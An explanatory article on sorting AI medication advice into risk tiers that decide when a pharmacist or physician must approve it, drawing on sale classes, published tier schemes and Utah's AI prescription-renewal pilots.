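# AI medication advice in risk tiers, from unsupervised non-prescription suggestions to pharmacist and physician sign-off

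## What the tiers are and who may authorise a medicine

Clinical decision support is software that gives advice about a particular patient's care. For decades it mostly meant warnings on a doctor's or pharmacist's screen. Newer systems, many built on large language models, give advice to patients directly. They can suggest a painkiller, compare it with the other medicines a patient takes and, in at least one American state, send a renewed prescription to a pharmacy. A wrong dose of insulin can do more harm than a poor suggestion about hay fever, so it makes sense to group cases by risk into tiers, each with its own rule about who must approve the software's advice.

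The basic design has three tiers. In the lowest, the software suggests non-prescription medicines, and its advice takes effect without a clinician seeing it first (autonomous release). For example, it might suggest an antihistamine after someone with hay fever answers a few questions. The middle tier is for moderate cases, where a pharmacist must approve the advice. A person on blood-pressure tablets who wants ibuprofen might belong here, because the two can interact. Complex cases, such as choosing a first treatment for a new illness or changing the dose of a blood thinner, go to a physician in the highest tier. Passing a case to a higher tier is called escalation.

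Hospitals already use partial versions of this system. Pharmacy Times (2025) describes verification tools that approve low-risk orders automatically and send high-alert medicines, those most likely to cause serious harm after a mistake, to a pharmacist. *The role of digital pharmaceutical governance in alleviating health inequality* describes a system in the Chinese city of Sanya that sorts prescriptions into red, yellow and green. *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* (Zavaleta-Monestel, Castro-Gamboa and Mora-Jiménez, 2026) makes the fullest argument for grading AI advice in this way. It proposes more human review the more severe, irreversible or hard to monitor an action is. Its scheme is stricter than the three-tier design, since high-risk actions need both a pharmacist and a prescriber, and the low-risk functions are mostly preparatory work such as summarising a medication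 history or drafting questions for a professional. The scheme is the paper's own proposal and has not been prospectively validated.

### Advising, authorising, dispensing and monitoring

Discussions of "AI prescribing" often treat four separate acts as one. Advising means telling a patient or clinician which medicine might suit. Authorising is the decision that makes the supply legitimate. For a prescription medicine, that decision is the prescription, which American law reserves to licensed professionals. Buyers make the decision themselves when the medicine is non-prescription. Dispensing means preparing the medicine and handing it over, and includes its own check. Monitoring comes afterwards and covers blood tests, side effects and whether the patient should still be taking the medicine.

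Two research systems discussed by Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues show how advising on a medicine differs from ordering one. AMIE, a conversational system that gives advice, planned treatment well in simulated consultations and beat primary care physicians on the harder questions of a test built from US and UK medicines references. MIRA could order tests and write prescriptions in a sealed-off copy of an electronic health record. Its prescriptions were least accurate on the route, meaning whether the patient swallows, injects or applies the medicine. A reader may notice and correct such an error in a conversation, but when software can execute the order, the error reaches the pharmacy and remains unless someone there catches it.

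The wording of advice also affects its risk. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) grades the medication content of chatbot answers from 1 to 5. A typical ibuprofen dose scores 1 as background information and 2 as an instruction ("you can take 400 mg"). The usual dose of a prescription medicine, given without knowing the patient's circumstances, scores 3. Changing the dose of an existing prescription scores 4, as does any dosing for a child, during pregnancy or for someone with kidney disease. Dosing for insulin and other high-alert medicines scores 5. The scale measures how much harm an answer could do and doesn't cover who should approve it, but its steps match the three tiers fairly closely.

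Monitoring is the act an automated process most easily omits, partly because a record of supply looks like a record of treatment. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) points out that, in home systems, people may take a log of someone opening a medicine box as proof that the person swallowed the tablet.

### The legal classes of sale

The tiers draw on the way governments graded medicines by supervision long before this software existed. The MHRA's *Medicines*, guidance from the UK regulator on reclassifying products, describes three classes. Supermarkets and corner shops may sell general sale medicines, such as small packs of painkillers, without a professional checking the purchase. The pack protects buyers by often holding only a few doses and by telling them to seek help if the ailment does not improve. Pharmacy medicines, which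 include emergency contraception, can be sold only in a pharmacy with a pharmacist present. Staff there may ask questions to make sure the medicine is appropriate, explain how to use it, and check whether the buyer needs to see a doctor. Prescription-only medicines, such as antibiotics, need a prescription from an authorised health professional.

The legal tests for these classes can help in designing tiers. A UK medicine must remain prescription-only if it can endanger health even when used correctly without medical supervision, if people often use it incorrectly and dangerously, if its effects need further investigation, or if patients normally receive it by injection. General sale is for medicines with a small hazard to health, a small risk of misuse and little need for special precautions, where wider sale would also be convenient. Under *The Human Medicines Regulations 2012*, a product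 is in the general sale class only if its authorisation or the licensing authority expressly places it there. A formulary, the list of medicines a system is allowed to handle, can follow the same principle, so that the software handles only the medicines listed.

Australia divides pharmacy sales more finely. Under the *Scheduling Policy Framework* of the TGA, the national medicines regulator, Schedule 2 covers medicines for minor ailments that people can recognise themselves, with a pharmacist available for advice. Schedule 3 medicines are pharmacist-only, and their safe use requires a consultation. The pharmacist must verify that the medicine is appropriate, counsel the buyer, and watch for serious disease whose symptoms the medicine might mask. If a doctor has recommended the medicine for a long-term condition, the pharmacist also monitors its continued use. Schedule 3 is the closest legal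 model for the middle tier. Schedule 2 also has something like a hard stop, a rule that no other factor can outweigh. A medicine likely to cause dependence or attract misuse cannot be included in the schedule.

The United States has only two general classes of medicine, non-prescription and prescription. An American pharmacist may well answer a question about a cold remedy, but the sale does not ordinarily depend on the answer. A middle tier of pharmacist sign-off therefore has no matching sale class there, and its designer has to find another basis for the pharmacist's authority.

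| Country | No professional needed | Pharmacist present or available | Pharmacist must take part | Prescriber must authorise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | General sale | Pharmacy medicine | No separate class | Prescription-only |
| Australia | Unscheduled | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | Schedule 4; Schedule 8 for controlled drugs |
| United States | Non-prescription | No separate class | No separate class | Prescription |

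For prescription medicines, the pharmacist's check becomes clinical and follows the prescriber's decision without replacing it. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* reports that pharmacists in American hospitals compare each order with the patient's kidney function, age, sex, weight, allergies and other medicines, and then examine the dose, route, frequency and duration. In the top tier, the pharmacist therefore still has a role after the physician signs.

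Sale classes are a good starting point for tiers, but one medicine can sit in several classes. In Australia, Healthdirect, a government health information service, lists smaller packs of paracetamol (acetaminophen in the US) and ibuprofen under Schedule 2 and larger packs under Schedule 3. The UK also permits higher doses, longer use and a wider range of conditions as supervision increases. A formulary entry therefore has to specify the dose, length of treatment and complaint as well as the medicine. Suitability also depends on the patient. Classes are based on a medicine's expected buyers, and a general sale product may be unsuitable for a child or during pregnancy. Regulators judged that people could manage with a label, and they were not considering chatbots. Their judgement supports letting people choose these medicines unaided, but it does not establish whether a particular piece of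 software advises them well.

### New prescriptions and renewals

Within the prescription class, a new prescription requires a diagnosis, a choice of treatment and a starting dose. A renewal is a further supply of a medicine that a clinician has already prescribed, at the same dose. A request that changes the dose is not a renewal. Because the hard decisions have already been made, a renewal only requires checking whether anything has changed, such as a pregnancy, worsening kidneys, a second medicine from another doctor, or a side effect that the patient has not connected with the medicine.

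That makes renewals easier as a group, but renewing a blood thinner can still be riskier than starting a mild skin cream. *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about AI prescribing, therefore asks for separate opinions on refills and new prescriptions, and divides each into low-risk and high-risk medicines.

Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) describes the main real-world case, a pilot in Utah. Since January 2026, a chatbot from the company Doctronic has handled renewals there for a list of 192 medicines for chronic conditions. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the chatbot confirms the patient's identity, looks for a valid prescription in a national pharmacy database, and then either sends the renewal to a local pharmacy or transfers the patient to a doctor. It also reports that doctors review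 every order in the first phase.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* excludes new prescriptions, controlled substances and changes to treatment plans. Because the pilot automates prescription renewals, it starts above the non-prescription tier, and its results provide little evidence about unsupervised advice on cold remedies. The pilot also shows how the four acts can depend on one another. Stanford Law School notes that physicians use the expiry of a prescription to bring patients in and check on other health problems. Automating the authorisation may remove a chance to monitor patients that nobody had written down as part of the process.

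### Three strengths of review

A requirement for human involvement means little unless it specifies when that involvement happens. Prior review, in which a clinician approves the advice before it takes effect, is the strongest form because it can stop an error before it reaches the patient. It is also the most burdensome, because every case must wait for a clinician.

In retrospective review, a clinician checks the advice after it has taken effect, either in every case or in a sample. A clinician who checks every case can telephone the patient to correct a mistake. How well this protects patients depends on how quickly a mistake would cause harm. A check the next morning will usually be soon enough for another month of the same blood-pressure tablets, but it may be far too late for a wrong insulin dose.

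Sampling is a weaker safeguard still. It can estimate an error rate and show whether it is drifting, but it offers very little protection to the individual patient. Suppose software releases 10,000 renewals, 50 of them wrong, and a pharmacist checks a random 5 per cent. On average, the 500 sampled cases will include two or three of the errors, and the other 47 or so patients will keep the wrong supply. The chance that the sample misses all 50 errors is roughly 0.95 to the power of 50, or about 8 per cent, in which case the pharmacist will report a clean record. Even these figures assume that the pharmacist recognises every error in the sample.

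American hospitals work close to the strong end. Inspectors expect a pharmacist to review nearly all orders in advance, with exceptions such as emergencies when waiting could harm the patient. Those exceptions need monitoring too. The Autonomous Pharmacy Advisory Board's *Catalog of Autonomous Pharmacy Metrics* (2024) proposes tracking the monthly percentage of automated cabinet dispenses that staff take without a pharmacist's review.

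Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues observe that "human-in-the-loop" can mean either a quick click on an alert or an independent assessment by someone with the power to refuse.

### Risk tiers and levels of autonomy

A risk tier applies to a single case, defined by the medicine, the patient and the request, while a level of autonomy describes how much the system does without people. The two are easy to confuse because both usually appear as short ascending scales.

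Hospital pharmacy has a well-developed scale of the second kind, the Autonomous Pharmacy Framework, first published in 2021. Omnicell's *The Autonomous Pharmacy* calls its five levels non-autonomous, limited, intermediate, highly autonomous and fully autonomous. (Omnicell sells pharmacy automation, so it has a commercial interest in promoting the higher levels.) At the lowest level, a pharmacy relies on paper records, scattered spreadsheets and manual counting. At the highest, automation covers the whole process and tracks each dose. *A facility-level self-assessment of Autonomous Pharmacy Framework levels*, by Goldsmith, Sullivan and colleagues, reports self-assessments collected from 119 facilities between March 2021 and January 2023. Scores averaged 2.77 out of 5 and ranged from 1.38 to 4.41. Pharmacy Times' *Building the Autonomous Pharmacy* (2026) still describes most organisations as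 stuck at the limited or intermediate levels. The framework's scores rate a whole facility, including its stock control and financial reporting, so a pharmacist cannot use them to judge whether a particular order is dangerous.

A European version of the framework brings the two ideas together. The EAHP, the European Association of Hospital Pharmacists, published it as a beta from a working group that EAHP acknowledges had Omnicell's financial support. One row concerns the review of medication orders:

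| Level | Who or what reviews medication orders |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody |
| 2 | Staff, during limited pharmacy hours, with no retrospective review |
| 3 | Staff with decision support, during limited hours, plus retrospective review |
| 4 | Prior review of all orders, with decision support |
| 5 | Automatic prior review of all orders, with people directed to high-risk cases |

At Level 1 a dangerous order passes unchecked, so low autonomy is not the same as caution. Level 5 cannot work without risk tiers, because the software must identify which cases to send to a person.

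A complete rule therefore names both the tier and the autonomy allowed within it. In Utah, a given renewal carries the same risk after doctors stop reviewing every order as it did before; only the system's autonomy changes. A grid by You and Zhou sets out the two dimensions for medication support at home. Tasks with minor consequences can run automatically, with clear feedback if they are routine and an explanation or review if they are unfamiliar. For tasks that could have serious consequences, they want an immediate way to undo or review routine ones and explicit confirmation before unfamiliar ones.

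In a study with 53 participants, they also compared three versions of a home system that recognises medicines and logs doses. People rated the fully automatic version lower for trust, autonomy and transparency, and preferred automation that saved effort but let them correct it. The study measured attitudes and did not test whether any version was safer. The middle version, which acts automatically but has an undo button, is also poorly suited to renewing medicines, because a patient can delete a mistaken log entry at any time but can fully reverse a mistaken renewal only before taking the first tablet.

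## Sorting medicines and tasks into risk tiers

A tiered system needs a default tier for each combination of medicine and task, since explaining what apixaban (a blood thinner) does is much safer than renewing a prescription for it. Pregnancy, failing kidneys and other facts about the patient can then raise the tier.

### Assigning a default tier

In *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, Pan, Liu and Liu (2026) set out a procedure for hospitals that also suits medicines. They first divide the work into tasks, such as summarising a record or flagging an interaction. They give each task a starting tier based on its clinical risk, its urgency, how easily someone can verify the output and how much the task relies on a physician's judgement. They then ask whether severe or irreversible harm, uncertainty, or possible bias against some patients calls for closer review. Finally, they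 specify who may act on the output, who must supervise and when a second reviewer steps in.

For medicines, each risk grade should apply to a full formulary entry, including the dose and the complaint, combined with a task such as a first recommendation or a renewal. Six criteria cover most of what can go wrong.

| Criterion | Question to ask | What raises the tier |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What is the worst harm a plausible mistake could do? | Major bleeding, a dangerous heart rhythm, very low blood sugar |
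| Likelihood | How often would the mistake happen among the system's users? | A common interaction or an easily confused dose |
| Reversibility | Does stopping the medicine undo the harm? | A stroke or permanent organ damage |
| Time to detection | How soon would the patient or a clinician notice? | Falling potassium, which may cause no symptoms at first |
| Laboratory monitoring | Does safe use depend on a test result? | Thyroid, kidney or potassium tests |
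| Misuse | Would some people give false answers to get the medicine? | Opioids, sedatives, stimulants |

Laboratory monitoring has its own row because a chatbot can interview someone at length and still not learn their potassium level. In *Designing and evaluating large language model-enabled clinical decision support for heart failure*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a system with a fixed rule against recommending a higher dose of spironolactone, or of similar heart medicines, without recent potassium and kidney results. Misuse matters because if patients lie to obtain a medicine, the software's other checks become unreliable, since most of them depend on what patients tell it.

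Averaging the six scores is a mistake because it can hide a risk of death. Flecainide, which steadies an irregular heartbeat, can also provoke a fatal rhythm. On a scale of 1 to 3, it might score 3 for severity and reversibility, 2 for detection and monitoring, and 1 for likelihood and misuse. The average of 2 would put it in the pharmacist tier. Using the highest score instead would send every headache to a physician, because a paracetamol overdose can also kill. A workable compromise is to judge severity within the limits of the entry, such as three days of paracetamol at the labelled dose, and to let a low likelihood reduce the tier only where data support it.

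Higher tiers also harm some patients by making them wait. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with people not taking medicines as prescribed. Delayed renewals account for only part of that figure, which also includes people who forget, cannot afford the medicine or dislike its side effects. But a patient who runs out of apixaban can have a stroke while waiting for an appointment, so a physician tier needs a way to provide a short supply in the meantime. In Utah, a pharmacist may already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's authorisation, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

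### High-alert lists and error scales

The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, publishes lists of high-alert medicines for hospitals, long-term care and community settings. Mistakes with these medicines are not necessarily more common, but they can cause more severe harm. The community list includes insulin, opioids, blood thinners and sulfonylureas (tablets that lower blood sugar in diabetes). A cautious designer can start every listed medicine at pharmacist approval or higher, whatever its other scores.

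Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues give a broader list of medicines and situations in which they would not let AI independently start, stop or substantially change treatment. Besides anticoagulants (blood thinners), insulin and opioids, it covers antimicrobials, chemotherapy, immunosuppressants, dosing for children, pregnancy and breastfeeding, and the withdrawal of medicines from frail older adults. Refusing a renewal can also stop a treatment, which is easy to overlook. If nobody follows up, the patient may run out, so refusals need a tier as well.

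For severity itself, American hospitals commonly use an index from the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention. It runs from A to I:

- A covers circumstances that could lead to an error, and B an error that never reached the patient.
- C and D cover errors that reached the patient without harm, with D for those that needed monitoring or treatment to make sure of it.
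- E and F cover temporary harm, with F for harm that led to a hospital stay.
- G is permanent harm, H is harm that required life-saving treatment, and I is death.

The council made the index for errors that have already happened, so a designer has to imagine a plausible mistake and judge which letter it would receive. Suppose the software renews a medicine at an old dose after a doctor has reduced it. With levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, the next blood test might reveal the mistake at D or E, but with apixaban the same mistake could reach H or I.

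Past ratings depend partly on luck, so they need careful interpretation. If a pharmacist catches a tenfold overdose at the counter, the error is rated only B, although the formulary entry that produced it may be very dangerous. Disagreements between software and reviewers are useful because they reveal mistakes that did no harm. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), reviewers in the Doctronic pilot score each disagreement between the software and a physician for risk. Such scores could be used to move a formulary entry to a higher or lower risk tier.

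### Sale class as a guide to risk

Sale class can fail as a shortcut for assigning risk tiers, even though regulators weigh many of the same criteria when they decide how a medicine may be sold. It fails for paracetamol and ibuprofen, which shops in both Britain and the United States sell without a professional's involvement.

An overdose of paracetamol can destroy the liver. The person may feel fairly well for the first day, but the antidote works best within about eight hours. Paracetamol therefore looks worse than many prescription medicines on severity, reversibility and time to detection. Supermarkets can still sell it because it rarely does harm at the labelled dose, and small packs help to keep people near that dose. A chatbot can't rely on pack size, because the person it advises may have three boxes at home or already be taking a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. The software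 therefore has to ask about other products and work out the daily total.

Ibuprofen can cause stomach bleeding and strain the kidneys, and the main problem is that certain other medicines raise both risks. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wants software to ask patients on blood thinners whether they have recently started an ibuprofen-type painkiller, and to send the renewal to a physician if they have. Ibuprofen is sold without a prescription based on its risks when taken by itself, so someone on the blood thinner apixaban can buy it at a petrol station with no questions asked, even though taking it would stop the software from renewing their apixaban.

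A medicine's sale class can also make it seem riskier than it is. Britain has long treated melatonin, a sleep aid, as a prescription medicine, while American shops sell it as a dietary supplement, although the substance is equally safe in both countries.

Sale class is still useful as a first filter. Limiting the lowest tier to non-prescription medicines restricts the software to choices buyers may legally make themselves, but each medicine must then meet the six criteria for the dose and complaint listed in its entry.

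### How the published schemes compare

Several groups proposed tier schemes in 2026 that grade somewhat different things. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* (Devanand, Verghese and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks by possible harm, reversibility and how much clinical judgement they need. Zhu and colleagues grade decisions in heart failure, and Pan and colleagues cover physicians' work in general.

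| Scheme | What it grades | Levels | New prescriptions | Dose changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues | AI functions involving medicines | Two: lower risk and high risk | Pharmacist and prescriber must both approve | Pharmacist and prescriber must both approve |
| Pan and colleagues | Physicians' tasks | Four: 0 to 3, with 0 the strictest | Tier 0: software may only offer information or options | Chemotherapy dosing in tier 0; flagging a kidney-related dose concern in tier 2 |
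| Devanand and colleagues | Tasks in intensive care | Three: 1 to 3, with 3 the strictest | Tier 3 if the software recommends treatment autonomously | Tier 3: governed research or pilots only |
| Zhu and colleagues | Decisions in heart failure | Four: low, medium, high and critical | High: a clinician must take part | High: a clinician must take part |

Anyone who borrows from more than one scheme could misread the tier numbers, because Tier 3 gives software the most freedom under Pan and colleagues' system and the least under Devanand and colleagues'.

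All four schemes reserve decisions on new treatments for a clinician and are similarly strict about the dose changes they cover. Their agreement has some value as professional opinion, but it isn't evidence about error rates. Devanand and colleagues call their tiers a basis for generating hypotheses, and Zhu and colleagues describe a concept without a working system. None of the four has a separate tier for renewals at an unchanged dose, the task Utah chose to automate. The closest match is Pan and colleagues' tier 3, where software may carry out routine steps under fixed rules with an audit trail. Their examples are follow-up scheduling, monitoring reminders and simple triage, none of which goes as far as authorising a medicine.

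Zavaleta-Monestel and colleagues reject autonomous prescribing altogether, partly because simulated consultations and past records can show that a system is capable but not that it harms fewer patients in a working clinic. Local conditions are another reason. An order can follow the guidelines and still be a duplicate, unaffordable or impossible to fill, and a test built from American and British references doesn't cover what a hospital elsewhere has in stock. They also worry about gaps in the record, such as a missing allergy, a late laboratory result or an unrecorded herbal remedy. Software that treats an incomplete record as complete may give advice that looks sensible but is dangerous, so they would have it ask for the missing information before recommending anything.

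Local conditions matter less for renewals, because the patient has usually been able to get and pay for the medicine already. Missing information is still as much of a concern, since a renewal check is meant to find out what has changed.

### Utah's formulary

Utah's pilot with Doctronic is the most detailed public example of where to draw the lines between risk tiers. The formulary in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) has 192 numbered entries, from acetaminophen to vitamin E. The law firm Polsinelli's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* gives the same number. Doctronic's own public list, *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary*, gives a total of 190 but contains 191 rows, missing only the draft agreement's entry for the lidocaine patch.

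In its May 2026 memorandum, the Office described four exclusions: controlled substances, injectables, short-course antibiotics and medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists also reviewed the formulary before launch, and the company removed some other higher-risk medicines on their recommendation.

The formulary does not fit that description. It includes levothyroxine, whose dose doctors adjust using thyroid tests; spironolactone, which can raise potassium to dangerous levels; and metformin, a diabetes medicine for which the Office itself lists kidney function as relevant. In its public account of the exclusions, Doctronic mentions controlled substances, injectables and antibiotics but not laboratory monitoring.

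The discrepancy matters because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy relied on this exclusion in a policy decision. Critics wanted Doctronic to have access to each patient's full health record. Without it, the software works from the patient's answers and from Surescripts, a national prescription database that does not reliably include laboratory results. The Office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, but let them decline both. It argued that a strict requirement would add little safety because the formulary already excluded the medicines for which a full record matters most. That argument is much weaker if the formulary includes levothyroxine, spironolactone and metformin, as it does.

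Other exclusions have gaps too. Doctronic lists Depo-Provera, an injection, as a brand name for medroxyprogesterone. The formulary also includes a headache tablet containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence.

More generally, the formulary's entries give a medicine, one or two conditions and a class, but usually no strength, form or maximum length of treatment. Those details matter for ketorolac, a strong anti-inflammatory painkiller, because American labelling limits treatment with the tablets to five days, while the pilot's shortest renewal lasts 30. The formulary alone would allow that renewal, but the software may well refuse it because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires Doctronic to limit renewals of each medicine according to the accepted standard of care.

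### What clinicians objected to

The broadest objection came from the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which asked the state in a letter of 20 April 2026 to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical assessment and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. By that reasoning, limiting automated renewals to certain medicines would not make them routine.

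The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It said that the software asks about side effects, interactions, allergies and whether the medicine still works, and that a physician was reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The second point holds only while that review continues.

The dispute stems from a disagreement about what to compare the software with. The Board had in mind a physician who reassesses the patient each time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said that in ordinary practice a covering clinician may approve refills from a queue after little review of recent tests, though it acknowledged that good national data on this are scarce. It also conceded that long-term records are most useful in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. Poor human review is a fair benchmark for deciding whether software makes care worse, but it doesn't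 justify leaving out a blood test that a patient needs.

Members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards also raised concerns about particular medicines. The Office responded on 6 May with proposals for four groups:

- Flecainide would leave the formulary, along with any other medicine for irregular heart rhythms.
- For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which all reduce clotting, the software would ask before each refill about bleeding, signs of a bleed in the brain, interacting medicines and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, with a physician visit at about day 90 and reviews twice a year after that. Current laboratory results would have to be on file before release.
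- For corticosteroids such as prednisone, the software could never renew a short course of tapering doses by itself. Long-term prednisone would require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter, with checks on blood sugar, bone density and the adrenal glands, which can stop making their own steroid during treatment.
- For chlorthalidone, a diuretic used for high blood pressure, the patient would need a blood test of salts and kidney function within 30 days of the first refill, and a physician visit at day 90.

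The proposals replace a simple yes-or-no formulary with conditions for each medicine, which is a clear improvement, but they follow the critics' examples rather closely. The bleeding rules name clopidogrel but not ticagrelor, which works in a similar way and is also on the formulary. The proposals set no blood-test rule for hydrochlorothiazide, a close relative of chlorthalidone. They also don't mention glipizide and glimepiride, two sulfonylureas that can cause severe low blood sugar. Applying the same criteria to all 192 entries would probably have caught these omissions.

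Whether the state adopted any of the four is unconfirmed. They appear in the memorandum as proposals, and the signed agreement predates them. Flecainide is on Doctronic's public list, but the list is undated, so it doesn't settle the question. ABC News reported in July 2026 that physicians were still reviewing every order, so a doctor would at least have seen any flecainide renewal up to then.

### Legion Health's narrower list

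Utah has also tried a much smaller formulary. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) covers four pilots, including one run by Legion Health, whose software renews only non-controlled psychiatric medicines that people take long term. The Utah Department of Commerce gives SSRIs, a common group of antidepressants, as the main example. The software may not start a medicine or change a dose, and the agreement explicitly excludes benzodiazepines and antipsychotics.

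A narrow list makes the software's interview easier to design and test, because much the same questions about mood, suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy and side effects apply to nearly every patient. Doctronic's software, by contrast, needs suitable questions about inhalers, birth control, glaucoma drops and blood thinners, and a reviewer who judges one of these well may judge another less well. Errors are also easier to count when thousands of renewals involve a handful of similar medicines. On a list of 192 entries, a rarely requested medicine such as flecainide could go a long time without enough cases to reveal a problem.

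Doctronic's formulary includes both SSRIs and nortriptyline, an older antidepressant that is far more dangerous in overdose. A 90-day supply of nortriptyline therefore deserves a higher tier than the same supply of sertraline, an SSRI, even though both treat depression. Even a narrow formulary leaves some risk, because an SSRI can trigger mania in someone with bipolar disorder, and a new bipolar diagnosis may appear in a health record but not in a prescription database.

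### Default tiers for common medicines and tasks

The table applies the six criteria to an adult whose only special risk factors are those stated. The placements are untested judgements, and in some jurisdictions the law will require a prescriber where the table lists a pharmacist. Apixaban is in a higher tier than it would be under Utah's proposals, which would let software renew it for patients who pass the screening and meet the conditions for tests and visits.

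| Medicine and task | Default tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting cetirizine, an antihistamine, for familiar hay fever | Software alone | The complaint is mild, and side effects such as drowsiness wear off quickly |
| Suggesting paracetamol for a headache, for up to three days | Software alone | Harm is rare at the labelled dose, but the software must ask about other products containing paracetamol |
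| Suggesting ibuprofen to someone on regular medicines | Pharmacist | Interactions can cause bleeding or kidney damage, and the patient may not know which medicines matter |
| Renewing atorvastatin, for cholesterol | Pharmacist | A mistaken renewal usually does harm slowly, but a newly added medicine may interact with it |
| Renewing levothyroxine | Pharmacist | The right dose depends on a thyroid test, which the pharmacist must be able to see |
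| Renewing chlorthalidone | Pharmacist, between physician visits | Salt levels can fall without symptoms, so a recent blood test is essential |
| Renewing apixaban | Physician | Too much can cause a fatal bleed, and a gap in treatment can lead to a stroke |
| Repeating a short course of prednisone | Physician | A new flare-up needs a new decision, and repeated courses add to the long-term harm |
| Renewing flecainide | Physician | It can provoke a fatal heart rhythm, especially if heart disease has developed since the last prescription |
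| Starting a prescription medicine or changing its dose | Physician | The decision depends on a diagnosis, an examination or test results, and no earlier prescription has settled it |

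## Moving an individual patient to a higher tier

A default tier suits a patient with nothing unusual in their history, but that history can change between renewals. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, often finds that a patient's situation has changed after six months, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

Sometimes the right dose changes even though nothing seems to have happened to the patient. For people who take apixaban because of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, the US label recommends half the usual dose if they meet at least two of three criteria: being 80 or older, weighing 60 kg or less, and having a blood creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more, which suggests weak kidneys. A woman who weighs 58 kg therefore needs the lower dose from her eightieth birthday, and renewing her old dose after that would be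 wrong.

Three kinds of trigger can move a patient to a higher tier: hard stops, checks for interactions and contraindications, and the model's own uncertainty. Three invented patients show how they work:

- Maya, 29, wants something for the hay fever she gets every spring. She takes no other medicines.
- Tom, 68, asks for ibuprofen for a sore knee. He takes apixaban.
- Ruth, 74, wants to renew her apixaban and mentions that she has started to bruise easily.

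### Hard stops

Legion Health's agreement with Utah sets fixed rules for moving a patient to a clinician. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, the software must do so if it detects suicidality, severe adverse effects, signs of mania or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a human review. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026) adds worsening symptoms and any mismatch in the patient's identity or prescription. Pharmacists can also escalate cases. The rules have not yet been tested with patients. On 2 December, Constantin (2026), in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, reported that the company still planned to launch the pilot by the end of the year.

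Before these stops apply, the formulary excludes lithium, valproate, clozapine and any medicine that needs new blood tests or an ECG for safe renewal. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* reports that patients must also be stable and have had no psychiatric hospital stay in the past year. The interview therefore starts with a fairly low-risk group and mainly has to detect recent changes.

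A hard stop should pass the case from the software to a clinician without ending the treatment. Studies have linked the antidepressant paroxetine, taken in early pregnancy, to heart defects in the baby, but stopping it can bring back severe depression. A clinician has to weigh those risks with the patient, so the software shouldn't simply refuse the renewal.

Even when the rule for moving a patient to a higher tier is fixed, detecting its trigger often takes judgment. Software can easily recognise a request for a human. Suicidality is harder to detect, because a patient may answer "no" to a direct question and later write that the family would be better off alone. A language model then has to decide whether that sentence counts as a trigger. Designers can reduce the problem by asking about each danger directly, with buttons for the answers, and by letting free text add a trigger but never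 cancel one.

Someone also has to respond once a case is escalated. TechRepublic reports that urgent Legion cases are supposed to reach a clinician's queue within 24 business hours. If a business day has eight hours, that is three working days, so a patient who reports suicidal thoughts late on a Friday could wait until late on Wednesday. In *Smarter Psychiatry. Faster Refills. Safer Care*, the Utah Department of Commerce instead promises immediate review. Whatever the queue time, the software should immediately give a patient who reports suicidal thoughts a crisis line.

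Doctronic's triggers are less specific. Its agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires escalation when complexity exceeds "predetermined safety thresholds", when information conflicts, or when the patient's condition suggests a complication from the medicine. The agreement doesn't state the thresholds, so outsiders can't check whether they are sensible. One precise rule sends the case to a Utah-licensed provider if the Surescripts database shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule.

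The agreement is weaker when the software can't match the name on the label to the patient or can't read the prescription details in the photograph. In those cases, the software gives the patient an email address for technical support. Legion's rules send identity and prescription mismatches to a clinician, which is safer for someone like Ruth if she has only a few tablets left.

### Interaction and contraindication checks

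An interaction check compares a medicine with everything else the patient takes, and a contraindication check compares it with the patient's conditions, allergies, age and possible pregnancy. For known dangers, both can be lookups in a reference database, which give the same result every time. A language model is more useful before the lookup, for example to work out that "the blood thinner starting with E" is probably Eliquis, a brand of apixaban, and to ask the patient to confirm it.

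Tom's request triggers an interaction check, because ibuprofen adds to the bleeding risk from apixaban. His case goes to a pharmacist, who can find out whether he has already taken any ibuprofen, suggest paracetamol if it suits him, and send him for urgent care if he has black stools, a sign of bleeding in the gut.

The software needs both a dispensing record and the patient's own answers, because each covers gaps in the other. If Tom forgets to mention apixaban, Surescripts will probably show it. But if he asks to renew apixaban after buying ibuprofen at a supermarket, no dispensing record will show the ibuprofen. The software has to ask about it, preferably by brand name, because many people don't think of a shop-bought painkiller as a medicine.

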